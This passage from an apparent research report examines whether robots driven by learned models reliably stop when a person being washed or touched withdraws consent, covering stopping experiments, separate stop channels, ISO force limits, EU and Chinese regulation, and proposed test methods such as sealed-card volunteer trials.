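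A bigger problem with applying this remedy to consent is that Liu, Wang and colleagues' model learns that a task is always prohibited, whereas a wash is permitted until the woman changes her mind. The instruction, the pad and her arm may be the same a second before and a second after she says "stop". The model would need many examples in which her signal was the only difference, including signals as faint as stiffening. It would also need to learn a response other than holding still, because holding still could leave the pad pressing on her neck. The researchers acknowledge that a robot already in contact with something may need to withdraw in a controlled way.

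### A second model that listens

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of the same model at once. One controls the robot while the other listens to the user. When the user asks the robot to stop, the listening copy produces a halt token, a reserved code that the surrounding software treats as a command. The software then interrupts the copy controlling the robot and halts the robot, so the system does not rely on that copy to stop itself.

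To teach the listening copy when to produce the token, the researchers inserted requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recordings of robot tasks and paired each with the correct response. Before this training, the model responded correctly to an emergency stop request in none of their tests. Afterwards, it did so in all of them.

They then tested the system on a real humanoid robot, with 30 trials of each kind of interruption. Emergency stops and interruptions of the robot's speech worked every time, and switching to a new task worked in 93.3% of trials. In the failures, the listening copy did not recognise the new instruction as a request for action, so the robot replied in words and carried on with the old task.

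This is encouraging, because the stop does not depend on whether the acting copy would respond correctly to the word. But 30 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 20, and the researchers did not report how long the robot took to stop. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. A halt may well be quicker, but if it took that long, a pad moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel about 23 centimetres before stopping.

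The task-switching failures also suggest how the system might miss a polite refusal. If the woman said, "I think that'll do, thank you," the listening copy might classify this as conversation, and the robot might thank her and keep washing. When the robot does switch tasks, it first reverses its recent movements to return to its starting position. This makes sense above a table, but a washing robot would drag the pad back over the skin it had just wiped.

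Running two copies requires more computing power. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes a single model that listens and speaks while it acts and can be interrupted partway through a task. This avoids a second copy, but the network carrying out the task must then also recognise that it should stop.

### Training the model or overriding it

VITA-E's halt command overrides the acting copy but still relies on a large learned model to recognise the request. A separate stop channel can be much simpler. A keyword detector, a torque threshold or a sensor on the bed rail sends a signal straight to the robot's controller, which discards the remaining actions in the batch and ignores whatever the model produces next. VoiceGuard's wheelchair arm has such a channel.

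| Situation | Model trained to stop | Separate stop channel |
|---|---|---|
| The woman says "stop" during a stroke | May finish the batch, and may then carry on | Cancels the batch if the detector recognises the word |
| She pushes the pad away | Has no direct information about the push unless engineers add force readings | Responds if the push is strong enough to cross the threshold |
| She says "not my neck" | Could learn to avoid her neck and wash elsewhere | Can stop the robot, but other software must work out what she still permits |
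| The robot is holding or supporting something | Could learn a response that suits the situation | Needs a suitable response programmed in advance |
| Engineers retrain the model | May stop less reliably than before | Is unaffected if it shares nothing with the model |

Training is attractive because people express refusal in many ways, and a fixed list of words and thresholds will miss some. A trained model might also pause at a doubtful remark, before the person has to say "stop". But the model's behaviour can depend on the task, the stage of the task and even chance differences in training, as Jang and colleagues' drifting robot arms show. Engineers would have to retest it after every update.

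A direct override also seems to hold the arm steadier. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their retrained model with a scripted hold, in which ordinary software commanded the arm not to move. The object in the gripper ended up an average of 1.3 centimetres from its position at takeover with the scripted hold and 3.1 centimetres with the retrained model. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because the researchers chose only tasks in which it worked. Still, if software can already detect that the robot should hold still, there is little reason to rely on the model to do it.

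The separate channel depends entirely on its detector. If it fails to recognise "stop" from someone with severe dysarthria, or her push is too weak to cross the threshold, the model carries on. Jang and colleagues' results show how narrow a safeguard can be. They calculated that software blocking all movement whenever the instruction was blank would prevent every unwanted task in the blank runs. However, "do something" and "xxx" would pass the check, and the models completed about as many unwanted tasks with those instructions as with a blank one.

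The channel also needs a safe way to end contact that suits the task. Conventional control software should carry out the retreat, because a learned model might steer the pad back towards the skin.

After the retreat, the channel has to keep the model from controlling the robot. If the channel lifted the pad away, deleted the instruction and then returned control to the model, all six of Jang and colleagues' models would probably start moving the robot again. *DERAIL* suggests that changing the instruction to "remain still" would be little better. The model should regain control only after a carer has reset the robot and the woman has agreed to new terms.

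A washing robot could reasonably use both methods, provided the model can never cancel a stop from the separate channel. The trained model might then catch some refusals that the detector misses. The channel must still meet the reliability that safety standards require, however well the model seems to behave.

### From bowls and bottles to people

All the stopping tests described here involved objects rather than people, and most took place in simulation. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Liu, Wang and colleagues used a physical robot. *DERAIL* used a real arm to pick up blocks, but the arm was switching tasks rather than stopping. VITA-E's physical humanoid did stop, but the researchers had trained it to handle cans and toys. Unlike these objects, a person can flinch or pull away, and can be hurt by a gripper that stops against them.

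In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks closer to a bed bath. Robots touched, pushed or scrubbed the forearm, upper arm or abdomen of a simulated patient whose soft tissue and joints moved under pressure. The model π0.5 completed 1 of 140 runs, and that one failed the checks on force and on touching the correct region. A more conventional program, in which a language model chose from prepared movements, completed 102 runs, but only 79 passed the checks. The force limits were 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen.

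The researchers had not trained π0.5 for care, so its score is weak evidence of how well a specially trained model would wash someone. The results do show that a robot can complete a task on a person's body while pressing too hard or touching the wrong place. The simulated patient never resisted or asked the robot to stop, so the benchmark could not measure whether a robot would miss a withdrawal of consent.

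It is therefore still unknown how often a model trained to wash people would carry on after a refusal, or how hard it would press while it continued. These experiments also don't show whether it would stop when someone pulled an arm away, or follow the arm as though it were a bowl that had moved.

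## What safety standards and laws require

The most detailed rules on contact between people and robots were written for factories and do not apply to a robot that washes a person in bed. The standards and laws that do apply set few numerical limits on contact. They generally require a way to stop the robot, but leave open whether it must detect that the person wants it to stop.

### How factory robots may share space with people

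ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), known as ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool and the workspace. The 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, mostly in Part 2. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including whether the arm holds a sponge or a knife. According to *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025), the United States has adapted both parts as its own standard, and Canada was preparing to publish the same material.

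Part 1 lists three capabilities that let a robot share space with people. The first is hand-guided control, in which a worker steers the arm by hand, usually while holding a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is half pressed. It stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch, since an alarmed person may do either. A woman who can grip could hold a similar switch while a robot washes her, and it would stop the robot whether she went limp or stiffened. In the factory, though, the person guiding the robot holds the switch, and nobody is lying under the tool.

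The second capability, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the minimum distance in ISO/TS 15066 is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, and C is an allowance for a reaching hand and for errors in measuring positions. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 0.5, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.3. With a braking distance of 7.5 centimetres and an allowance of 15, the distance is

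1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.15 ≈ 0.92 m

A robot cannot wash anyone from 92 centimetres away, so this method is no use during the wash. Afterwards, it could keep the robot at a distance until the woman agrees to new terms.

That leaves power and force limiting. Part 1 covers the robot's ability to limit force, but the person who installs the robot still has to assess the finished application, so an arm sold with force limiting may not be safe with a washing pad on the end.

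### Where the force limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 gave separate limits for sustained and brief contact. Sustained contact, which engineers call quasi-static, occurs when the robot traps part of the body against something and keeps pressing. Brief contact, called transient, is an impact from which the body part can recoil. For most regions, the specification allowed twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained contact. These are some of the 2016 limits:

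| Body region | Sustained force | Brief impact | Sustained pressure at one measured point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value given | 110 N/cm² (jaw muscle) |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140 N/cm² (neck muscle) |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² (abdominal muscle) |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160 N/cm² (shoulder joint) |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180 N/cm² (forearm muscle) |
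| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² (thigh muscle) |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 220 N/cm² (shin) |

A designer should take current values from the 2025 edition, but these are the figures on which many engineers built their robots.

The robot has to respect both the force limit and the pressure limit. A flat pad covering 50 square centimetres of the neck would reach the force limit at 150 newtons, when the average pressure was only 3 newtons per square centimetre. If the pad slipped and a hard edge of half a square centimetre pressed on the neck muscle, the pressure limit would apply first, at

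140 × 0.5 = 70 N

Most of the pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. ISO set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Read literally, this means about three-quarters of the measurements were at or below the limit, so many volunteers would have felt some pain before the pressure reached it. The force limits came from a review of earlier research.

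The factor of two for brief impacts was an approximation. Roland Behrens and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg have tested impacts by swinging a pendulum against volunteers with increasing intensity until they reported pain. These tests are better evidence for setting impact limits than doubling a figure for slow pressure. But a washing pad mostly presses and slides, so the limits for sustained contact matter more for the woman in bed.

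Neither kind of experiment measured what people would accept. Chen and colleagues' robot nurse wiped forearms with an average force of 2.4 newtons, and some participants still wished it had not touched them. The 2016 limit for sustained force on the forearm is more than 60 times that average. In the earlier response-time calculation, the frozen arm added 125 newtons under position control. That would exceed the limit for the abdomen but not for the neck, where the woman particularly dislikes being touched.

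The limits also assume a fairly robust person. ISO 10218 is for workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. A force that a healthy volunteer hardly noticed could hurt an 84-year-old with fragile skin. The much lower limits in He and colleagues' simulated care benchmark seem a more sensible starting point for care, but a manufacturer would still need to test them with the people the robot is meant to serve.

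### How reliable a stop has to be

A force limit protects people only if the part of the robot that enforces it works. Machine-safety engineers grade safety functions like this one by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). The level reflects how often the function is likely to fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. At level *d*, the average chance of a dangerous failure is less than one in a million per hour of operation.

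Suppose a robot washes people for three hours a day, or 1,095 hours a year. At the upper limit of level *d*, it would have about a 0.1% chance of a dangerous failure each year. A manufacturer with 1,000 such robots in use should expect about one such failure a year.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally called for performance level *d*, with a structure that could tolerate a single fault. Engineers reach this level with well-tested components, regular self-checks and often two separate channels, so that one broken wire does not disable the stop. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011. The new edition divides robots into two classes for functional safety and includes a test of the maximum force that a robot in the lower class can exert.

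A performance level does not measure how accurately a detector recognises what people say or do. Suppose a washing robot recognises nine out of ten spoken "stops", and a woman says the word three times a week. The robot will miss one about every three weeks because it is not good enough at recognising quiet speech, even though its electronics might run for centuries at three hours a day without a dangerous failure. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as built but interprets a situation wrongly. Makers of robots that touch people need evidence about the same kind of hazard.

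The usual method of choosing a performance level also gives little weight to unwanted touch. Engineers consider how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Someone in bed is exposed often and can hardly get away, but if the worst likely injury is a bruise, the method gives level *c*. If being washed by the robot cannot injure her, there is no physical risk to assess, even if she wants it to stop.

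A manufacturer can treat a missed withdrawal of consent as a harm in itself and choose the stop function's safety level accordingly. A button, grip switch or bed-rail sensor can reach a high level with established methods. That would be much harder with a speech recogniser, so it is better used to supplement the certified stop than to replace it.

### Care robots are outside the factory standard

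Part 1 of the ISO standard does not cover medical robots, healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots the public can access, or consumer products. It also excludes lifting or transporting people, and the hazards of uses with hygiene requirements. A robot that washes a disabled person in a care home could be excluded on several of these grounds. Part 2 has much the same exclusions, so fitting the arm into a complete installation does not bring it within scope.

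Manufacturers can borrow the industrial limits, but compliance with ISO 10218 is weak evidence of safety in a use that the standard excludes. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), is more relevant. It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. It includes robots that touch people and applies whatever the user's age or capability.

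The standard requires manufacturers to assess their robot's hazards and reduce the risks. The usual measures include emergency and protective stops. The standard also treats mental stress as a hazard, which is closer to the experience of unwanted touch than anything in the force table. ISO warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed in 2014, so manufacturers had to justify their own limits.

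That first edition was still the published one in the summer of 2026, but its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase. The new edition covers service robots for both personal and commercial use, includes the conditions for physical contact, and adds information on functional safety. BSI, the British standards body, explains that there was little experience of service robots in use when ISO wrote the first edition, which gave too little attention to the particular hazards of each type. The new edition's broader scope should make it easier to classify a robot such as a washing arm mounted beside a bed, which is not obviously a servant, an assistant or a carrier.

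ISO does not intend the new edition to cover medical applications. In Europe, whether the Medical Device Regulation applies depends largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. A robot sold to rehabilitate an injured arm is probably a medical device. One sold only to keep people clean may not be, but the regulation could apply if the manufacturer advertises it as compensating for a disability.

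If the regulation applies, the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and show that the materials touching the patient's skin are suitable. For electrical devices, manufacturers usually follow IEC 60601-1, a family of standards that covers emergency stopping and moving parts that could trap a patient. A related standard covers rehabilitation robots. If a medical device is also a machine, European law can add machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

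None of these standards or laws sets a general force limit for washing someone's neck, and medical-device law does not replace national law on consent to care.

### What changes in Europe in January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It still requires an emergency stop, except on machines where one would not reduce the risk. Releasing the stop control may permit a restart but must not cause one. Manufacturers of machines that interact with people must also consider the risks of contact and the psychological stress the interaction may cause.

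One new provision comes closer to requiring machines to detect unwillingness. Where relevant, manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must adapt them to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement, and to tell operators the machine's planned actions. A regulator could reasonably argue that this covers refusal, since a washing robot that ignored a woman pushing it away would not be responding appropriately.

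However, the wording is a weak basis for such a duty. The list of words and gestures seems to describe how the machine communicates, and does not clearly require it to recognise a person's signals. The provision also appears under ergonomics, which mostly concerns operators, the people who install, run, clean or repair the machine. The woman is an "exposed person" under the regulation, but she may not be an operator unless she controls the robot. It is hard to find an express duty in the regulation that contradicts Haklidir's view that robots are not required to check for consent.

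The regulation could still affect how manufacturers build a detector, because it requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A neural network that triggers the protective stop when someone stiffens might count as such a component, though this is less clear if the network stops learning before sale. Either way, the requirement gives manufacturers another reason to keep a simple switch or force threshold in the stop channel.

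Complying with the industrial standard, ISO 10218-1, does not by itself establish legal compliance in the EU. The standard's European annex links its clauses to the old directive, covering stops, starting and control systems. The annex describes the standard as one voluntary means of compliance, which gives a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. A manufacturer selling under the new regulation needs to check which standards the EU has cited for that law.

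The AI Act adds duties for some robots. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products as high-risk if those products need outside assessment. Human overseers of a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For a washing robot, the overseer would probably be a carer, and the Act does not expressly give the person being washed the same control. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so manufacturers will need to check the amended text for the dates.

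The Act may also make some ways of detecting unwillingness harder to use. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face or body. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the definition may not cover software that scores a grimace for pain, but it could cover software that interprets the same grimace as reluctance. That software would then be high-risk, and whoever used it would have to tell the people exposed to it. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so a factory would need such a reason to use a robot that inferred discomfort from workers' faces.

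These restrictions protect people from intrusive monitoring, but they favour robots that respond to a push, a word or a switch over those that read faces or heart rates. This fits the engineering evidence, where those two signals were the least dependable. A manufacturer who wants to use them should say so when agreeing the terms, and should still let the woman have the wash if she refuses the camera.

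The Act does recognise withdrawal in one setting, when developers test certain high-risk systems outside the laboratory. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. As in the walking study, this is only a right to leave the research.

### Humanoids and China's proposed ethics standard

Existing standards don't suit humanoid robots well, because many humanoids fall over if a stop cuts their power. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. China is writing many more standards for humanoids, and faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan from August that has a 2028 target date and covers ethics as well as testing and safety.

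China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes them as recommended standards, so they are not mandatory. They cover general requirements, perception, decision-making, movement, manipulation and simulated testing.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the figures. A humanoid should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people. It should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and in at least 85% with fragile or easily deformed objects. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, calls these figures minimums. They are useful for comparing robots in a warehouse, but an 85% success rate with fragile objects would be alarming in a robot that holds people's arms. The speed limit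 also adds little protection once the robot is touching someone, since a washing stroke is likely to be much slower than the limit.

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, one of them on ethics, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The public had from 3 to 9 December to respond. The consultation is about whether to start writing these standards, so no manufacturer has to comply with them yet.

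Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the ethics standard would require users to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. Robots would have to keep reminding people that they are interacting with a robot, and have a single control for switching off their emotional mode. They would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence. The ministry intends the standard for humanoids that work close to people, including in home care, elderly care and childcare.

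The Chinese plan would make a person's agreement to physical contact a design requirement, whereas the European laws regulate machines, data and risk. Users would have to actively confirm the contact in advance (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*), so a robot could not treat silence as permission.

The reports do not mention what happens if a user changes their mind after confirming. A woman could confirm a hug and want to be let go two seconds later, but the robot would already have met the reported requirement. Switching off the emotional mode might not free her, since the robot could stop speaking affectionately and still keep its arms closed. A manufacturer might even use the stored confirmation to argue that she had agreed to everything that followed.

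The reports also do not define two terms. "Intimate physical interaction" might mean only hugs and sexual contact, or might include washing and dressing. The "user" might be the person being touched, the relative who bought the robot or the care home that runs it. If a manager could confirm contact on a resident's behalf, the rule would do little to protect the resident. The drafters still have time to define both terms and to require the robot to let go when the person being touched no longer wants the contact.

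Two days earlier, the country's science ministry had published ethics guidelines that come closer to a right to stop. Wen (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, reports that they call for people to be able to pause, adjust or end a robot's actions. Under the guidelines, developers of robots for long-term companionship should assess whether users will find it hard to leave, and provide a way out. They must not make longer use a design goal. A companion robot that asked for "one more minute" at the end of every hug would go against the spirit of the guidelines.

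These guidelines are also much weaker than a mandatory standard, because the ministry issued them as a reference for research institutions and researchers (Gu, 2026, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*). They put informed consent under the same heading as data compliance, much as Lintvedt complained that roboticists do. An October report on embodied AI had linked stopping more clearly to personal freedom. In People.cn's *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (2026), Zhang Shizong of the China Electronics Standardization Institute describes shut-off options as a way to preserve users' freedom to decide. Preserving that freedom is a better reason for a stop control than preventing injury alone, because it applies even when the touch is harmless.

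The table compares what each instrument requires. The entries for the ISO standards are based on their published scopes and clause titles and on the 2016 specification, and those for China are based on official announcements and press reports.

| Instrument | Stop control | Force limit | Prior agreement to touch | Detection of unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, factory robots | Yes, emergency and protective stops | Yes, through power and force limiting | None found in Part 1's clause titles | None found in Part 1's clause titles |
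| ISO 13482:2014, personal care robots | Yes | Manufacturer must justify its own | Not mentioned in the scope | Not mentioned in the scope |
| ISO 13482, final draft | Not specified in the summary | Considers contact; no figures in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, with exceptions | Contact risks covered, but no figures | No express duty | No express duty; some machines must respond "appropriately" to people |
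| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Yes, for overseers of high-risk systems | No | No express duty in ordinary use | No express duty; may restrict some methods |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Depends on the device's risks | No general figure | Left to national law in ordinary care | No express duty |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Not reported | Not reported; suggested speed limit near people | Not reported | Not reported |
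| China's robot ethics guidelines | Yes, but advisory | Not reported | Informed consent, grouped with data compliance | Not reported |
| China's proposed humanoid ethics standard | For the emotional mode; none reported for touch | Not reported | Yes, for intimate physical interaction | Not reported |

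## Testing whether the robot reliably stops

To find out whether a washing robot stops when someone wants it to, people have to withdraw consent many times, in many ways, while a tester measures what the robot does. A buyer cannot learn this from a force limit or a performance level. It makes sense to begin with tests that cannot hurt anyone. The tester defines a successful stop, lists what could go wrong, checks the sensors and the stopping mechanism separately, and runs the whole robot on instrumented dummies before it touches a volunteer. These steps are borrowed from tests of other robots and of fall detectors, and the combination is untried.

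### What counts as a successful stop

If the woman in bed says "stop", the response time should start when she begins the word. VoiceGuard measured its delay from the end of the word, so that figure would understate the response time.

The test also needs a definition of when contact ends. *Hand-Object Contact Transition Detection in Egocentric Video* (2026) defines the release of an object as the first video frame of sustained separation, and treats brief gaps, such as those between repeated taps, as part of the same contact. By that rule, a robot's pad that lifts for half a second and comes back has not ended contact. The video annotators excluded cases where they couldn't identify the moment of release. A robot tester should keep such cases, because a pad hidden by bedclothes or caught under an arm may take the longest to withdraw. A thin pressure sensor on the pad would record the release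 time that the video misses.

After a clear refusal, a workable pass mark is for the pad to leave the skin within one second, add no more than 5 newtons of force as it withdraws, and stay off until the person gives new permission. After an ambiguous sign such as stiffening, the pad should lift just as quickly, and the robot may ask once whether to continue. The one-second limit is a judgement, since none of the studies described here measured how long people will tolerate unwanted contact. A robot that is lifting someone needs a different limit, such as starting to lower them within a second. The tester should set all these limits before the first trial, to avoid loosening them afterwards to pass a stop that took 1.3 seconds.

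### Hazards of a mammography robot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the list of hazards. Its robot, MammoBot, has two arms that hold up patients too weak to keep the positions needed for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. The contact is therefore firm and sometimes uncomfortable, and a patient may encounter the robot only once every three years.

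The team worked with radiographers, radiologists, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries to draw the procedure as a flowchart, then analysed it using two methods. For Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), they went through each step and considered what would happen if the robot omitted it, did it when it shouldn't, did it too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works, for example because a person misunderstands the machine. This second analysis identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, plus seven general kinds of error. A patient might, for instance, fail to report discomfort or report it too late to prevent an exposure.

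MammoBot has several layers of protection. Its software will not go on to the next stage until it has confirmed conditions such as a stable posture. The patient can say "stop", or the radiographer can use the control screen, and either triggers a protective stop. A separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors. The analysis found four ways in which a requested stop could go wrong:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Rating |
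|---|---|---|
| The robot does not recognise the request | Speech recognition fails; the screen misses an input | High |
| The robot stops too late | Slow speech processing; overloaded software | High |
| Only part of the robot stops | Communication fault; command sent to the wrong controller | High |
| The robot stops when nobody asked | Misheard speech; accidental press | Low |

Stefanakos and colleagues recommend several ways to request a stop, including at least one that is safety-rated and independent of the screen. They also want the robot to acknowledge the request and check that every motor has stopped.

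Their ratings are less suitable for withdrawn consent. The team rates the robot holding a patient for longer than necessary after the X-ray as an "annoyance", the same as a slow start-up. That is the scale's only level for non-physical harm, and the team acknowledges that one level is too few. For a washing robot, a missed withdrawal of consent should get the highest rating.

Two entries in the analysis also conflict. One requires the robot to go into a posture with low force and low rigidity after an interruption. The other gives a high rating to the hazard of removing support from a patient who still relies on it, which could happen if she said "stop" while leaning on the robot's arms. A tester should try this case with a weighted dummy.

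The team identified the hazards using a model of the procedure and expert judgement. They had used a 50-kilogram dummy to work out how much weight the arms must carry, and had demonstrated the robot with a colleague. They had not measured how often a spoken "stop" works, how long the robot takes to release someone, or whether their changes reduce the hazards.

### Testing the parts and then the whole robot

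Testing each part separately can help identify which one is at fault when the complete robot fails to stop. It also exposes a weak sensor that another sensor normally compensates for. To test touch sensing, a motorised gauge can press on the arm with known forces, at many points and in many poses. To test speech recognition, the tester can play recordings of as many people as possible saying "stop" near running water, including people with dementia or slurred speech. To test the stopping mechanism, the tester sends it an electrical stop signal at random points in a stroke and measures how long the pad takes to break contact.

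The whole robot can then wash a dummy that has soft skin, moving joints, force sensors and a loudspeaker in its head. A motor can pull the dummy's arm away or push it against the pad. At one trial every 30 seconds, 2,995 trials would take about 25 hours.

The simulated care benchmark by He and colleagues offers seven ready-made tasks, three on the forearm and two each on the upper arm and abdomen. The researchers pressed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a care manikin and adjusted the simulated body to respond in the same way. For the force limits, or "gates", they took published estimates of where pain begins and multiplied them by 0.35:

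- forearm: 100 × 0.35 = 35 N
- upper arm: 100 × 0.35 = 35 N
- abdomen: 60 × 0.35 = 21 N

The multiplier was chosen cautiously rather than measured, and it affects the results. With the multiplier at 0.35, the conventional program passed in 56.4% of its runs. It would have passed in 35.0% at 0.20 and 72.1% at 1.00.

Passing a force gate does not show that a robot stops on request. VoxPoser, a program that plans movements from a three-dimensional map of the scene, completed 39 of its 140 runs, and all 39 passed the gate. Its median peak force was 1.46 newtons, often too little to push or scrub properly. If the simulated patient had said "stop" at the start and VoxPoser had continued just as gently, its force score would have been the same. The conventional program located the body only once, before moving, so it could not have detected the patient pulling an arm away.

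A robot would even score lower on the benchmark for respecting a refusal. If it ended the wash on request, it would fail to complete the task, and if it paused to ask, it would lose marks for interrupted movement. A tester could keep the seven tasks but add a refusal at a random moment, then score whether the robot stops, how long it takes and how hard it presses in the meantime.

### Why acted refusals flatter a robot

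A volunteer who has agreed to push a robot away on cue will usually push firmly and in plain view. Tests that rely on such acting can be misleading, as they have been for fall detectors, which engineers have often tested on healthy people falling onto mats. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, trained six detectors on acted falls and tested them on both acted and real ones. On a scale where 1 means no missed falls and no false alarms, five of the six scored 0.94 to 0.98 on acted falls but 0.37 to 0.62 on real ones, mostly because they missed falls. The detector with the best score on acted falls caught 99% of them but only 37% of the real ones.

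The sixth detector, which relied partly on how hard the person hit the ground, had the worst score on acted falls (0.74) but the best on real ones (0.67). A buyer who compared the detectors only on acted falls would have rejected it. The problem was known by 2012, when Bagalà, Becker and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* that 13 published detectors caught an average of 57% of 29 real falls.

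*Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) calls the suspected cause "Stunt Actor Bias". A fit young person who falls on purpose does not have the muscle weakness or loss of sensation behind many real falls. An acted push would similarly lack the weakness and hesitation of a frail person reluctant to make a fuss. Posed faces are also unreliable, because deliberate and spontaneous expressions use different nerve pathways and can differ in appearance and timing (*Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction*, 2025).

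Carefully acted refusals can still help engineers find faults during development, but they should not count towards acceptance. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector whose makers modelled their laboratory falls on the most common falls among older people. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, but ten falls are too few to be sure that its true detection rate is above 50%.

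Real refusals should be easier to record than real falls. Collecting 100 real falls takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring, whereas refusals are common in dementia care. With permission, engineers could run the robot's cameras and microphones while human carers give ordinary care, and check which refusals the software misses. The recordings would also include people with advanced dementia, who could not take part in the volunteer trials on the same terms.

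### Letting volunteers choose in private

Trials with the robot itself should let volunteers decide when to end the contact. Before each wash, the volunteer could draw a sealed card. The instruction on half the cards is to let the wash run unless they want it to stop, and on the rest it is to end the wash at a moment of their choosing, in whatever way comes naturally. Nobody running the trial sees the card. Volunteers receive the same pay however long the wash lasts, and a cup of tea waiting nearby or water that slowly cools may give them a reason of their own to stop. The tester must not cause pain or fear. A carer stands by with the emergency stop, and if the carer has to use it because the robot did not respond to a signal, the trial counts as a miss.

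A refusal that the volunteer chooses privately is still milder than real distress, but it comes without a cue. The robot's operator does not know when to prepare for it, and the volunteer has no script to follow.

It is harder to establish when the wish to stop began. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, asked 41 people to press a mouse button when an approaching humanoid reached the limit of what felt comfortable. They measured the distance only after the robot had halted, so, as they point out, the result combined the person's decision with the time taken to press the button, communication delays, braking and measurement error. The robot walked at 0.4 metres per second, so half a second of delay would have moved the apparent limit by 20 centimetres.

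In a washing trial, the tester can record three moments separately. The volunteer presses a silent thumb switch, connected to a recorder but not to the robot, when they first want the contact to end. Raters watching a video find the first visible or audible signal, and the sensor on the pad shows when contact ends. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026), people taking a box from a robot said aloud when they began to pull in earnest. That was fine for collecting training data, because a human operator controlled the robot, but in a stop test the robot's microphone might pick up the announcement.

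People can take a long time to signal that they want a robot to stop. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), people took 2.1 minutes on average to ask for help after realising they needed it, and some never asked. Suppose the woman presses the thumb switch at 10:04 and says "stop" at 10:06. Even if the robot withdraws half a second later, she has had two minutes of unwanted washing. The tester should report such delays, and any wishes to stop that people never signalled, because they may mean that the stop signal is awkward or embarrassing to use.

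Pressing the switch may itself help people make up their minds. Some washes should therefore go ahead without it, with volunteers pointing out on a video afterwards when they made up their minds. Memory is imperfect, but a large difference between the two methods would be a warning that the switch could be influencing their decisions.

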